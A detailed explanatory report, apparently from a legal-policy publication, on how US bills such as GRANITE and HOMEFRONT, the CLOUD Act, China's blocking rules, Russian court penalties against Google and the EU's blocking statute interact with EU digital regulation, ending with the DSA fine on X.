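Suing an individual official is another possible route. According to *It's Time for a Federal GRANITE Act* (Byrne, 2026), the video site Rumble and Donald Trump's Truth Social sued a Brazilian Supreme Court judge, Alexandre de Moraes, personally in Florida over his orders to remove content. The FSIA does not cover individuals, but older immunity rules often protect officials for what they do in office, and Brazil has raised immunity in that case.

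### The GRANITE and HOMEFRONT bills

In October 2025, Byrne published a model bill called the GRANITE Act ("Guaranteeing Rights Against Novel International Tyranny and Extortion"). Several bills now use that name, so descriptions of "the GRANITE Act" often conflict.

Michael Rulli, a Republican from Ohio, introduced the federal version, H.R. 10174, in the House of Representatives on 27 August 2026. S. 5478 is a Senate bill with the same name. *America Strikes Back Against Foreign Censors With The Rulli GRANITE Act* (Byrne, 2026) quotes the House bill's main clauses. Under the bill, American courts could not enforce any judgment, fine, order or demand based on a "foreign censorship law", whether it came from a court or a regulator. An American who received one, even in an email that did not count as proper legal delivery, could sue for a declaration that it was unenforceable. A new exception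 to the FSIA would stop the regulator from claiming immunity.

A declaration is only a statement of the law. The court could not award damages or seize the regulator's property.

Warren Davidson, another Ohio Republican, introduced the HOMEFRONT Act, H.R. 10309, on 8 September. It too would allow a declaration, but would add an injunction (a court order to do or stop doing something), legal fees and $25,000 in damages. Its other provisions also go further than GRANITE's. It would bar American officials from helping a foreign government investigate or punish speech that the First Amendment protects, and bar the extradition of Americans for such speech. Companies could also contest a case in a European court without losing their right to object to the judgment in America.

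However, the HOMEFRONT Act may not cover regulators. Byrne (2026), in *Rep. Warren Davidson Introduces the HOMEFRONT Act*, points out that its definition of an order lists fines, demands and administrative actions "issued by a foreign court". Read literally, that excludes Ofcom and the European Commission, the bill's obvious targets. A judge might apply that phrase only to the final item in the list, since courts don't normally take administrative actions, but Congress could avoid the argument by adding a few words. The sponsor clearly means to include regulators, since his office's summary describes a right to sue "a foreign government or regulator" (Office of Rep. Warren Davidson, 2026).

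States have their own versions. Wyoming's bill passed the state House 46 to 12 in February 2026 but ran out of time in the Senate. It offered damages of at least $1 million but deferred to federal law on immunity. According to Tech Policy Press' *Wyoming's GRANITE Act Hints at Global Speech Battle to Come*, the chairman of the committee that handled the bill reportedly said that this deference left him unable to explain what the bill would accomplish. R Street Institute's *What Congress Can Learn From the GRANITE Act* explains that a state cannot create exceptions to the federal Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act (FSIA), so almost any lawsuit against a foreign government under such a bill would fail at once.

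States can still tell their own courts which judgments to refuse. In July 2026, ALEC's *Guaranteeing Rights Against Novel International Tyranny and Extortion* became a model for such laws. ALEC is a conservative group that drafts bills for state legislators. New Hampshire has a bill based on the model, and Wyoming plans to try again in 2027 with a bill that leaves out the right to sue. West Virginia's *Senate Bill 923* (2026), which included a right to sue, did not advance.

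| | GRANITE (federal) | HOMEFRONT (federal) | Wyoming, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a successful plaintiff gets | Declaration | Declaration, injunction, legal fees, $25,000 | $1 million or more |
| Foreign immunity from the lawsuit | Removed | Removed | Left to federal law |
| Progress | Introduced in House and Senate | In House committee | Passed state House only |

Neither federal bill appears to have reached a vote. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

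### Which European decisions the bills would cover

The ban on enforcement would mostly confirm how American courts already treat fines. The bills could make more difference to private judgments about speech outside defamation, like the one against the newspaper over an old bankruptcy. A judge can already refuse to enforce those on public policy grounds, but the result depends on the state and the judge, whereas a federal ban would apply in every state.

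Much would depend on what counts as a censorship law. Under the GRANITE Act, such a law must conflict with the First Amendment and must also either restrict or target expression, or compel disclosures that would chill it. Alexandersson (2026), writing for a Swedish digital rights group in *GRANITE ACT*, notes that not every DSA decision would qualify. The Commission's case against AliExpress over illegal products is hard to describe as censorship. But the definition refers to a "law", and the DSA is a single law that covers both online shopping and hate speech. A judge would have to decide whether to assess the whole regulation or only the article that the company had broken.

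The HOMEFRONT Act deals with this better, because its ban depends on whether the First Amendment would have protected what the company did.

Even the fines on 4chan might not all conflict with the First Amendment. In June 2025 the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on websites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. Given that ruling, a British requirement for age checks does not obviously conflict with the First Amendment, though 4chan could argue that the British rule is broader. The age-check fine is more than four-fifths of what 4chan owes.

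Byrne thinks the GRANITE definition is broad enough to protect software and AI developers, and that Cloudflare or a payment company could use it against an order aimed at one of its customers. The disclosure clause might matter most for AI companies, since the Commission's main powers under the AI Act begin with demands for documents. A company would still have to show that handing over material such as its safety tests would chill someone's speech.

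Suing the Commission would raise another difficulty, because the EU is not a state. A federal appeals court held in 2014 that the EU's predecessor, the European Community, counted as an agency of its member states under the FSIA. By that reasoning, the GRANITE Act would cover the Commission, though Congress could say so explicitly.

An older bill in Congress, the *Protect U.S. Companies from Foreign Regulatory Taxation Act* (2025), applies more directly to the GDPR than either of these. It would bar American courts from enforcing judgments under foreign "digital market" rules, which include any law that restricts the use of personal data lawfully collected under American law. The bill doesn't require a link to free speech, so it could block even the award to the 400 Dutch members. But it protects only large platforms that do business with the federal government, and companies that the president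 designates.

### A small site and a company with an Irish subsidiary

The tractor forum's owner can already ignore a fine from a European regulator without much risk to his property in Ohio, but he can't get an American court to confirm this while the regulator stays in Europe. If the fine was for a post that the First Amendment protects, the GRANITE Act would let him ask for a declaration, which might reassure his bank or a potential buyer of the site. He would have to pay his own lawyer, though, and the lawsuit could easily cost more than the fine. The HOMEFRONT Act, if it covers regulators, would let him recover his legal fees and $25,000.

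Neither bill would help him in Europe. A court there could still order internet providers to block the forum if the conditions were met, and the police could arrest him at an airport if he was wanted for a crime.

The bills would change very little for a company with a subsidiary in Dublin, because European authorities can collect from the subsidiary without an American court. If the Commission addressed its decision to the Irish subsidiary alone, the subsidiary probably couldn't sue in America either, because both bills protect a "United States person". The damages would also be small, since $25,000 would cover less than ten minutes of a €5 million daily penalty under the DSA.

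Byrne accepts this limit, writing that global companies would have to consider giving up their assets in countries like Britain to benefit fully from the American shield. Alexandersson thinks this might suit small platforms with strong convictions, but Europe is too profitable for Meta or Google to leave. They could instead keep separate rules for Europe and America, which they can already do without an act of Congress.

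American courts would have the same trouble enforcing an injunction against the Commission that European regulators have enforcing their decisions in America. A judge in Ohio could order officials in Brussels to withdraw a fine, but could not make them do it unless the court could seize European public property in the United States. The FSIA protects such property separately, and Byrne expects a major court fight over whether the HOMEFRONT Act removes that protection too.

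### The case for the bills

The supporters' best argument is that threats work even when nobody can carry them out. Davidson's office says that almost all the American businesses that received Ofcom's demands for information quietly complied. A site owner who gets a letter mentioning prison may not know about *Huntington v. Attrill*, and finding out costs money. A statute is easier to rely on than a line of old cases and some remarks by a judge in Washington. (Replying to a demand for information is not the same as removing speech, however, so the replies do not show how much Americans have lost.)

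Even without the bill, American law prevents the enforcement of foreign fines and of most foreign judgments that penalise protected speech. NetChoice, a technology industry group, is therefore wrong to claim that only the bill would stop foreign judgments from being enforced against Americans.

The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, makes a more careful case in *How the GRANITE Act Fights Foreign Censorship of Americans* (2026). It regards GRANITE as an extension of the SPEECH Act, which passed Congress unanimously, and particularly likes GRANITE's lack of damages. An Illinois privacy law that lets people claim fixed sums without proving harm has produced many opportunistic lawsuits, and R Street fears that Wyoming's million-dollar awards will do the same. It also doubts that private lawsuits are the ideal way to fight foreign censorship.

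The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also supports the bill. In *The GRANITE Act*, Inserra (2026) argues that the bill would protect Americans of all political views and offer targeted relief.

Byrne would have preferred large damages. Under his original design, a regulator that threatened a $25 million fine could have owed that much in damages. He calculated that Ofcom could have owed £72 million, its annual budget for online safety, for four emails. He now thinks Rulli's milder bill is more likely to pass, and that the embarrassment and expense of an American lawsuit would be enough to deter most regulators.

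### The objections

One objection is that the United States owes other states immunity, whatever Congress thinks of their laws. In 2012 the International Court of Justice held that immunity is a legal obligation and not just a courtesy, whereas Byrne calls the FSIA a gift from Congress to foreign governments. Italian courts had let victims of Nazi war crimes sue Germany, and the international court ruled by twelve votes to three that this was unlawful, even though nobody disputed the crimes. This immunity protects acts of state authority, and fining a company under a public law is a typical example. The immunity bars the trial itself, so limiting the remedy to a declaration doesn't avoid the problem. American judges would apply the statute anyway, because in their courts an act of Congress prevails over international custom.

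Other countries could also retaliate by letting their own citizens sue American agencies. President Obama cited this risk when he vetoed a 2016 bill that let families of September 11 victims sue Saudi Arabia. Congress overrode him, and the wave of foreign lawsuits he feared does not seem to have followed. The risk may be greater here, because American agencies routinely regulate foreign companies. For example, a French bank that the US Treasury had fined over sanctions could then ask a court in Paris to declare the fine invalid.

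The United States also acts against foreign websites, sometimes more forcefully than Europe does. In 2011 American officials seized the .com and .org addresses of Rojadirecta, a Spanish site that linked to streams of football matches, although Spanish courts had found the site lawful. They could do this because the companies that manage .com and .org are in the United States. No European regulator has that kind of control over an American site. The officials returned the addresses in 2012 without proving their case.

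American states apply their age-check laws to foreign pornography sites, much as Ofcom does. A Czech company was among those that challenged the Texas law. Pornhub, whose owner operates largely from Montreal, blocked visitors from Texas in 2024 rather than comply. If Canada copied the GRANITE Act, Pornhub's owner could presumably ask a judge in Montreal to declare the Texan demands unenforceable.

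## What happens when another country's law forbids what EU law requires?

The company usually has to choose which law to break, because judges on each side apply their own law and leave the company to deal with the consequences of breaking the foreign one. Such conflicts are less common than companies suggest. Two laws conflict only if obeying one means breaking the other, and in most disputes one law is stricter, so the company can obey both by following that one.

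American law, for example, generally lets the owner of the tractor forum in Ohio track visitors without asking them, whereas EU law often requires consent. If he asks for consent, he breaks no American law. Yahoo was in a similar position with its Nazi auctions. The First Amendment limited what the American government could ban, but it did not oblige Yahoo to host the auctions. The US Supreme Court reasoned similarly in 1993, when American plaintiffs accused London reinsurers of conspiring to restrict insurance cover in the United States. The reinsurers pointed out that British law allowed their agreements, but the Court saw no conflict because British law did not *require* them.

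Even when foreign law flatly prohibits what EU law requires, a company may be able to avoid the conflict. The foreign government may grant permission, or the company may be able to follow EU law in the EU and the foreign law in the other country.

### An American warrant for emails in Dublin

In 2013 a federal judge in New York issued a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails in a drug-trafficking investigation. Microsoft kept the emails in Dublin and refused to hand them over, arguing that the warrant did not extend to Ireland. An appeal court agreed in 2016. The government took the case to the Supreme Court, but Congress passed the CLOUD Act in March 2018, before the Court ruled. Under this law, a provider within American jurisdiction must hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", even if it stores the data abroad.

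Conversely, under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign order to disclose personal data has effect in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) explains. Without such an agreement, a provider may still be able to send the data abroad on the GDPR's other grounds, which Article 48 leaves intact.

The European Data Protection Board's final *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* (2025) explain that a company needs a legal basis for disclosing data to a foreign authority and a ground for transferring it out of the EU. An international agreement can provide both. Hunton's *Data Transfers to Third Country Authorities* (2025) notes that a foreign authority's request alone provides neither, though the company may find them elsewhere in the GDPR.

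Suppose the FBI is investigating an investment fraud and serves a warrant on a cloud company in Seattle for the emails of a Dutch customer in Utrecht. The company's Irish subsidiary stores the emails in Dublin.

The company's safest option is to ask the prosecutors to use the treaty between Ireland and the United States. An Irish court could then order the disclosure, which would let the company obey both countries' laws. But treaty requests can take many months, and prosecutors who already have a valid warrant may not want to wait.

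The company can also challenge the warrant. The CLOUD Act gives it 14 days to do so if the customer is not American and does not live in the United States, and if disclosure might break the law of a foreign government that has a data-sharing agreement under the act. Britain and Australia have such agreements, but neither Ireland nor the EU appears to. The company would therefore have to rely on comity, an older doctrine under which a judge weighs factors such as the importance of the evidence, other ways of getting it, and the interests of both countries.

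American courts have rarely excused foreign companies from handing over evidence that their home country's law forbids them to provide. In the leading case, from 1987, people injured in an aircraft crash in Iowa demanded documents from the French manufacturer, Aérospatiale. A French statute made it a crime to provide them. The US Supreme Court held that American judges could order the company to produce the documents anyway, although they should take French interests into account. In practice, judges have overwhelmingly preferred the American interest in evidence, according to Geopolitechs' *Nuctech Case And A Clash Between China's Anti-Extraterritorial Blocking Rules* (2026). France also weakened the companies' argument by hardly ever enforcing its statute. The first known conviction came in 2007 and led to a fine of €10,000.

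If the challenge fails, the company needs a justification under the GDPR for handing over the data. It can't rely on the legal basis for complying with a legal obligation, because the obligation must come from EU or member state law. The legal basis for protecting someone's life would cover a request about a kidnapping but not one about a fraud. The company could argue that it has a legitimate interest in avoiding punishment for contempt of court, but in a 2019 assessment of the CLOUD Act, European regulators thought the customer's rights would generally outweigh that interest.

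These tests still apply if the Seattle company asks its Irish subsidiary for the emails. The Board's final guidelines also cover this arrangement, and the subsidiary still needs both a legal basis and a ground for the transfer. The EU-US Data Privacy Framework may provide the ground for the transfer if the Seattle company has joined it, but it doesn't provide the legal basis.

So the two laws conflict in the fraud case if the prosecutors insist on the warrant and no exception applies. The company then risks contempt of court in New York if it refuses, or a GDPR fine if it complies. No data protection authority appears to have fined a company for obeying an American warrant, which makes the choice easier than the law alone suggests. In June 2025 a Microsoft lawyer told a French Senate inquiry that he could not guarantee that the company would never hand French data to American authorities,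 though he said it had not happened.

The company could have avoided much of this by letting customers hold their own encryption keys. The CLOUD Act does not itself require providers to be able to decrypt data, so the company would have had only encrypted emails to hand over.

The EU now makes similar demands. Since August 2026, its e-Evidence Regulation has let prosecutors in one member state order a provider that serves the EU to hand over data wherever it is stored. An American law from 1986 generally bars American providers from giving the contents of messages to foreign governments unless there is a data-sharing agreement. The two laws conflict, as European legislators expected. The provider has ten days to object, and a court in the prosecutor's country then weighs the two sides' interests. The court can uphold the order even if it agrees that the laws conflict.

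### Nuctech's mailboxes

China controls data leaving the country more directly. Article 36 of its 2021 Data Security Law bars organisations and individuals in China from giving data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement bodies without official approval. Article 41 of its Personal Information Protection Law, also from 2021, contains a similar rule for personal information.

The main European test of these rules concerns subsidies rather than data protection or AI. In April 2024 the Commission inspected the Warsaw and Rotterdam subsidiaries of Nuctech, a Chinese company that makes security scanners for places like airports and ports. It acted under the Foreign Subsidies Regulation, which lets it investigate whether support from a non-EU government gives a company an unfair advantage. When the inspectors asked for several employees' emails, the subsidiaries replied that these employees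 were Chinese citizens and that their mailboxes were on the parent company's servers in China.

The Commission told the subsidiaries to preserve the mailboxes and hand over the contents. The subsidiaries asked the EU's General Court, which ranks below the Court of Justice, to suspend the demand while it considered their case. They argued that the Commission had no power over data in China and that complying would break Chinese law, including criminal law.

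In *Nuctech Warsaw Company Limited and Nuctech Netherlands v Commission* (2024), the president of the EU General Court refused the companies' request in August. On the Commission's power, he relied on competition cases in which EU law applies to conduct abroad if it has "foreseeable, immediate and substantial effects" in the EU. He thought the Commission could therefore ask companies outside the EU for information about such conduct, because businesses could otherwise thwart investigations by keeping their data elsewhere.

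His answer on Chinese law was mostly about evidence. The subsidiaries had not explained why they could not open the mailboxes, for example from laptops connected to the Chinese servers, or why Chinese law bound companies established in Europe. The subsidiaries warned that disclosing state secrets could lead to up to seven years in prison, but they had not shown that any mailbox contained state secrets. The Chinese rules forbid disclosure only without approval, and the subsidiaries had not shown that anyone had asked the Chinese authorities for it. They had therefore not proven a conflict.

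But he also reasoned that, even with better evidence, Nuctech could not in principle rely on another country's rules to escape EU law, because it had chosen to do business in the EU. The subsidiaries appealed and lost in March 2025. According to Simmons & Simmons' *FSR and Nuctech* (2026), the Court of Justice treated possible Chinese fines as essentially financial damage and found the other threats unproven or too uncertain.

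The Commission's position is awkwardly close to the one American prosecutors took against Microsoft, that access to the data matters more than the server's location. But Microsoft's American headquarters could obtain emails from its Irish subsidiary, whereas a subsidiary in Warsaw may not be able to make its parent in China hand over data.

That difference is now at the centre of the main case. The Foreign Subsidies Regulation lets inspectors demand information "accessible to the entity subject to the inspection". Nuctech's lawyers say in VBB's *EU Foreign Subsidies Regulation (FSR)* (2026) that the dispute concerns 21 mailboxes, which the company had archived in China before it had any reason to expect an investigation. If so, Nuctech did not move them to hide them, which weakens the argument about evasion. *Nuctech's IT choices in focus as EU judges weigh demands* (Crofts, 2026) reports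 that the company defended its freedom to organise its computer systems at the hearing in April 2026. The Commission's lawyers replied that businesses active in Europe must follow its rules. The court does not appear to have given judgment by early December 2026.

### China forbids cooperation

The day before that hearing, the Chinese government announced new rules against what it considers improper foreign jurisdiction, according to Xinhua's *China issues rules on countermeasures against foreign states' unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026). China already had blocking rules, mainly against foreign sanctions and trade restrictions. The new decree, No. 835, works alongside them, as White & Case's *China issues new countering improper extraterritorial jurisdiction regulations* (2026) explains.

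China first used it against the Nuctech investigation, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *China Designates EC FSR Measures during EC Investigation of Nuctech as "Unjustified* (2026). On 15 May 2026 the Justice Ministry announced that the EU's cross-border inquiries in the case were improper and that no organisation or individual may "implement or assist in implementing" them. The commerce ministry, MOFCOM, said the Commission was also forcing Chinese banks to cooperate.

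Complying with the foreign measure could have serious consequences for anyone with business in China. Jeremy Mei Ziyang, a law student at Wuhan University, describes them in *China's Countering Improper Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulation Blocked EU's Extraterritorial Data Acquisition* (Mei, 2026). The government can fine a person who complies or bar that person from dealing with Chinese companies, and Chinese businesses that lose money as a result can sue for damages. Mei thinks enforcement against European companies with no assets in China would be largely symbolic. Nuctech's subsidiaries probably can't rely on that, because their parent company is in China.

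Before the announcement, the subsidiaries had to persuade a European judge that a general Chinese law might cover their emails. Now the conflict is real, because the Chinese government has forbidden cooperation in their own case. They can still apply to the Justice Ministry for an exemption, so the Chinese government will decide whether the conflict continues, and it may well prefer that it does.

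None of this affects the president's more basic reason, that companies doing business in the EU must obey its rules. The Commission can also decide the case without the emails. If a company withholds evidence, the Commission can use other available facts, which may be much less favourable to the company. Geopolitechs describes an investigation into Chinese coated paper around 2010, when Chinese banks did not fully disclose their lending records because of confidentiality rules. The Commission compared the loans with more expensive financing elsewhere and concluded that the paper companies had received large subsidies. The companies challenged this in court and lost. The Chinese order could therefore harm the company it is supposed to protect.

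American courts have sometimes been more willing to excuse companies that were following foreign law. In 2021 an appeals court in New York dismissed a price-fixing claim against Chinese vitamin C exporters because Chinese law had required them to coordinate their prices. Mei writes that EU law has no equivalent doctrine to excuse a company that a foreign government has compelled to break EU rules.

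Simmons & Simmons expect the final Nuctech judgment to influence investigations under other EU laws, perhaps including those on online safety and AI. A Chinese company that makes general-purpose AI models could face the same problem if the AI Office demanded records held on a server in Hangzhou. It might need Chinese approval to send the records, and could be fined under the AI Act if it didn't send them.

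### Russian channels on YouTube

Conflicts over content are often easier to avoid, because a platform can show a video in one country and hide it in another. Even so, Google faced a very large bill in Russia.

Within a week of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the EU banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik. The ban covers anyone who helps distribute their content in the EU, including video platforms. Google's YouTube blocked their channels in Europe and soon after blocked Russian state-funded media worldwide, which the EU had not required.

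Google was already in a legal dispute in Russia over another channel, Tsargrad, whose main owner, Konstantin Malofeyev, was under EU and American sanctions for his role in eastern Ukraine. The British High Court's *Google LLC & Anor v NAO Tsargard Media & Ors* (2025) recounts the dispute. Google closed Tsargrad's accounts in July 2020, citing American sanctions. The contracts required disputes to be heard in England, but a law Russia had passed a month earlier let Russians under sanctions sue at home instead. In April 2021 a Moscow court ordered Google to restore the account and set a penalty of 100,000 roubles (about €950) for each day of delay, with the daily amount doubling every week.

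After *n* full weeks, such a penalty adds up to 700,000 × (2ⁿ − 1) roubles. That is about 716 million roubles after 10 weeks and more than the annual output of the world economy after 34. A Russian appeal court capped Tsargrad's penalty at 1 billion roubles for the first nine months but let it grow without limit after that. Google's expert witness, Yarik Kryvoi, told the High Court that the usual penalty in Russian cases unconnected with sanctions was 1,000 roubles a day.

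Other channels, including RT, filed similar claims. By October 2024 the total fine in a case about 17 channels had reached 2 undecillion roubles, a 2 followed by 36 zeros, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe (2024). Russia's Supreme Court rejected another appeal in February 2026, according to *Russian Supreme Court upholds Google's $1 quintillion fine* (Hüseynzadə, 2026).

Google tried to separate the two legal systems by temporarily restoring Tsargrad's account and letting people in Russia watch the channel. In September 2023 it closed the channel again, this time because of EU sanctions. Those sanctions bind European companies wherever they operate, and Google's Irish company provided some of the services. That company therefore faced conflicting laws even if nobody in Europe could see the videos. The conflict over RT's channel in Europe was simpler, because the EU prohibited what the Russian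 court had ordered.

### Collecting an impossible sum

In Russia, the channels seized more than £50 million in assets from Google's subsidiary, which filed for bankruptcy in 2022. According to the law firm Stevens & Bolton, they also tried to enforce their judgments in South Africa, Algeria, Egypt, Hungary, Kyrgyzstan, Serbia, Spain, Turkey and Vietnam.

A television company linked to the Russian Orthodox Church had some early success in South Africa, where it persuaded a court in June 2024 to freeze Google's assets in the country (Crouth, 2024, *High court grants Russian Orthodox Church permission*). The freeze secured the assets in case the company won, but did not give it any money.

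Google then sued the broadcasters in England. In January 2025 Judge Andrew Henshaw permanently barred three Russian broadcasters from enforcing the judgments outside Russia. According to The Star's *Google wins UK injunction over YouTube block on Russian broadcasters* (2025), he relied on the terms requiring the parties to take their disputes to England. He did not need to decide whether Google had been right to block the broadcasters. In a follow-up case that September, the High Court's *Google LLC & Ors v Nao Tsargrad Media & Ors* (2025) noted that he had also provided for an inquiry into damages.

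A federal court in California issued a preliminary injunction against Tsargrad on similar grounds, according to Monckton Chambers' *Google LLC Plaintiff v NAO Tsargrad Media, et al Defendants* (2025). The judge added that the Russian courts had violated American public policy by treating American courts as incapable of giving Russians a fair hearing. Neither court can do much if a broadcaster stays in Russia and ignores its orders, but judges in other countries may hesitate to enforce a judgment that it won by breaking a contract.

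Since December 2024, EU sanctions rules have barred member states' courts from enforcing judgments based on the Russian law that Tsargrad used.

Perhaps for that reason, the most recent attempt in France relies on a different claim. The Star's *Google faces $129 million French asset freeze after Russian ruling, documents show* (2025) reports that the liquidator of Google's Russian subsidiary obtained a temporary freeze on French assets. A Russian court had found that a dividend of about 10 billion roubles, which the subsidiary paid in 2021, was illegal. French judges are familiar with liquidators recovering a company's money for its creditors, even if penalties over YouTube channels helped to create the debts. The freeze would expire unless the liquidator asked a French court within a month to recognise the Russian ruling. In 2026 a Belgian court also ordered protective measures against Google's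 assets but had not yet considered the merits, according to the Russian news site The Insider.

### Warnings from Washington

The US government objects to European rules partly because of their effect on Americans. *FTC Chair Warns Tech Firms* (Ridgway, Simon and colleagues, 2025) reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, wrote to more than a dozen technology companies on 21 August 2025. European data protection authorities ask the same agency for help with American companies.

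In the letter, which the FTC published, Ferguson warned that companies might violate Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices, if they censored Americans or weakened their security to satisfy a foreign government. He named the DSA and two British laws, the Online Safety Act and the Investigatory Powers Act. He argued that Americans do not expect a company to censor them on a foreign government's behalf, so a company that did might deceive them, especially if it did not tell them why.

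Ferguson was mainly worried that companies would apply one policy everywhere to save trouble, "even when the foreign government's requests do not technically require that". As he describes it, this is not a true conflict, because a platform can follow the DSA in Europe and use different rules in America. But the letter makes applying a single policy riskier for a company like TikTok, which changed its worldwide guidelines with the DSA in mind.

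His argument is strongest on encryption. If a company promises that nobody else can read its users' messages and then secretly weakens the protection, it has misled them, whichever government asked for the change. The FTC has brought cases over false security promises for more than twenty years. His argument about censorship is weaker, because a platform that publishes its content rules and follows them is not obviously deceiving anyone. The Supreme Court also held in 2024 that a platform's choices about which posts to show can be protected speech, so an American agency that punished those choices would itself risk violating the First Amendment.

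Encryption can also be harder to vary by country than content is. In early 2025 the press reported that the British government had ordered Apple to provide access to users' encrypted data, including the data of people outside Britain. Weakening everyone's encryption would have exposed Apple to the claim that Ferguson describes. Apple instead withdrew its strongest encryption option for cloud storage from users in Britain and kept it elsewhere.

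American export controls can cut Europeans off from a service altogether. These rules require companies to get government permission before sending certain goods, software or technology abroad. Their use against Anthropic's models in June 2026 did not conflict with the AI Act, because no EU rule requires a company to offer its models in Europe.

### The EU's own blocking statute

The EU began telling companies to disobey foreign laws long before China did. In 1996 the United States threatened to punish foreign companies for certain dealings with Cuba, Iran and Libya. The EU responded that year with Regulation 2271/96, usually called the blocking statute. In 2018, after President Trump withdrew the United States from the international agreement on Iran's nuclear programme, the EU added more American sanctions on Iran to the statute's list of foreign laws.

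The statute bars European courts from enforcing foreign judgments based on the listed American laws (Article 4). It also bars European companies from complying with those laws (Article 5), although the Commission can authorise them to comply if refusing would seriously damage their interests or the EU's. Anyone who suffers a loss because of the American laws can sue whoever caused it (Article 6). China's decree has close equivalents to the ban on compliance, the exemption and the right to sue, but China's Justice Ministry can apply it to new foreign measures as they arise, whereas the EU's ban covers only the laws on its list.

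The leading case concerns Bank Melli, an Iranian state-owned bank whose Hamburg branch bought its phone and internet services from Telekom Deutschland. In November 2018 the United States put the bank back on its sanctions list. Less than two weeks later, Telekom gave notice that it was ending all the bank's contracts. Its parent company, Deutsche Telekom, earned about half its turnover in the United States, so it had a great deal to lose if the American authorities objected.

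A German court asked the Court of Justice whether Telekom had broken the blocking statute. In *Bank Melli Iran* (C-124/20), decided in December 2021, the judges held that fear of American sanctions is enough for Article 5 to apply, even if no American authority has ordered the company to do anything. This matters because companies usually comply before any authority contacts them.

Proving why a company ended a contract is harder. German law let Telekom end the contracts without giving a reason, and the judges accepted that the blocking statute does not change this. But if the evidence suggests at first sight that the company was obeying American sanctions, the company has to prove that it had another reason, such as the customer's failure to pay its bills.

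If Telekom could not do so, the German court could cancel the termination and keep the bank's phones connected. The court first had to consider whether this would cost Telekom too much, and could take into account that Telekom had not asked the Commission for an exemption. The General Court later made a similar point against Nuctech, whose subsidiaries had not shown that anyone had asked the Chinese authorities for permission.

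The EU therefore expects its own companies to resist American law, while its courts don't let Chinese-owned ones use Chinese law to resist the EU's. It is reasonable to argue that the cases differ, because Telekom was serving a customer in Hamburg under a contract that had little connection with the United States, whereas Nuctech's employees were working in the EU. But each side decides for itself which connections count, and the Chinese government can point to servers in China.

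The EU's blocking statute has done little to keep European companies in Iran. The French oil company Total gave up a large gas project there in 2018 after failing to get a waiver from American sanctions. Member states set their own penalties for breaking the statute, and many are modest, while a company that ignores American sanctions can lose access to American banks and much of its ability to do business in dollars.

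## How has the fine on X become a dispute between governments?

In December 2025 the Commission fined X, Elon Musk's social network, €120 million under the DSA, mostly over transparency, although much of the American criticism of the DSA is about censorship. The US government called the fine overreach. It then banned a former EU commissioner from the United States and threatened European companies with trade restrictions, and in September 2026 it asked an EU court to let it support Musk's side.

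### The three breaches

The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) finds three breaches, all dating from 28 August 2023, when the rules for very large platforms began to apply to X.

The first concerns the blue checkmark. From 2009 Twitter, as X was then called, gave it to well-known people after confirming who they were. Soon after Musk took over in October 2022, anyone could buy one for $7.99 a month. Impersonators of Donald Trump, LeBron James and the drug company Eli Lilly appeared so quickly that the company paused sales after two days. It later added some checks, but human reviewers spent an average of only 53 to 79 seconds on each account, according to Fabbri (2026) in *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*. Users had to get through three clicks, a pop-up and a separate help page to find out what the badge now meant. The Commission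 concluded that X was deceiving people, which Article 25 forbids, because it had kept the badge's look but changed its meaning.

The second breach concerns advertising. Article 39 requires very large platforms to keep a public, searchable archive of the advertisements they show. X's archive made users choose one country, one advertiser and a period, so they could not search for an advertiser they didn't already know about. Every report took 3 minutes and 20 seconds, even if it was empty, because the page checked for updates 100 times at two-second intervals. A journalist investigating a fake investment scheme across the EU would have had to guess the advertiser's name, request a report for each of the 27 member states and wait an hour and a half. A French study also found that the archive contained only 58% of the advertisements shown to a sample of users.

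The third breach concerns researchers, who have a right under Article 40(12) to data already public on the platform if they are studying its risks to the EU. X closed Twitter's free academic programme in 2023. It approved no applications under the new rule before 26 January 2024, and by May it had rejected 95.8% of them. The Commission also objected to X rejecting some applicants only because they worked outside the EU, so American universities could benefit from the decision.

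### Is it about speech?

None of the three findings requires X to remove a post. The DSA does not redefine which speech is legal, as the International Center for Law & Economics' *When a Blue Checkmark Becomes a €120 Million Problem* points out. The Commission opened a case about illegal content on X in 2023, but the decision to fine X does not settle it. The Jerusalem Post's *US clashes with EU over $136 million fine* therefore wrongly describes the fine as the result of X's failure to tackle illegal and harmful content.

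The badge comes closest to speech. It is X's own statement about its users, and paying for it also moves a subscriber's replies higher up the page. But American law does not protect misleading commercial statements, and the Federal Trade Commission regularly sues companies over them.

The other two breaches are about disclosure, which American judges sometimes treat as a matter of free speech. In 2024 an appeals court sided with X against a Californian law that made platforms report how they moderate content such as hate speech. In 2019 another court blocked a Maryland law that required news sites to publish details of their political advertisers. An American judge might therefore find a constitutional problem with the EU's archive rule, but that would fall far short of showing that the Commission had censored anyone.

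A newer investigation could lead to a more direct conflict over speech. In January 2026 the Commission began examining Grok, the AI chatbot built into X, and the software that recommends posts to users.

### How the Commission set the amount

The Commission fined X €45 million for the badge, €35 million for the advertising archive and €40 million for its treatment of researchers. It set the highest fine for the badge because the badge harmed users directly and broke one of the DSA's few outright prohibitions. The Commission also considered how long the breaches had lasted (at least 27 months) and how many people in the EU used X. It counted in X's favour that the law was new and this was the first such decision.

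Musk accused "EU Commissars" of choosing the fine first and inventing the reasons later (Reynolds, 2025, *Why has the European Commission fined X*). The decision runs to more than 180 pages, much of it evidence, so the claim that the reasons were invented later is hard to take seriously. But the decision contains no calculation showing why the figure is €45 million rather than, say, €30 million. The Commission answers that in competition cases, EU courts require it only to state the factors it took into account.

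The fine is small by the standards of the DSA. X reported 94.8 million monthly users in the EU in April 2025, so the fine comes to about €1.27 per user, less than half the rate for AliExpress.

### Who is the "provider" of X?

The most contested part of the decision is who has to pay. The Commission addressed the decision to X Internet Unlimited Company in Dublin, two American holding companies above it (X Holdings and X.AI Holdings), and Musk. They are jointly and severally liable, so the Commission can demand the whole fine from any one of them.

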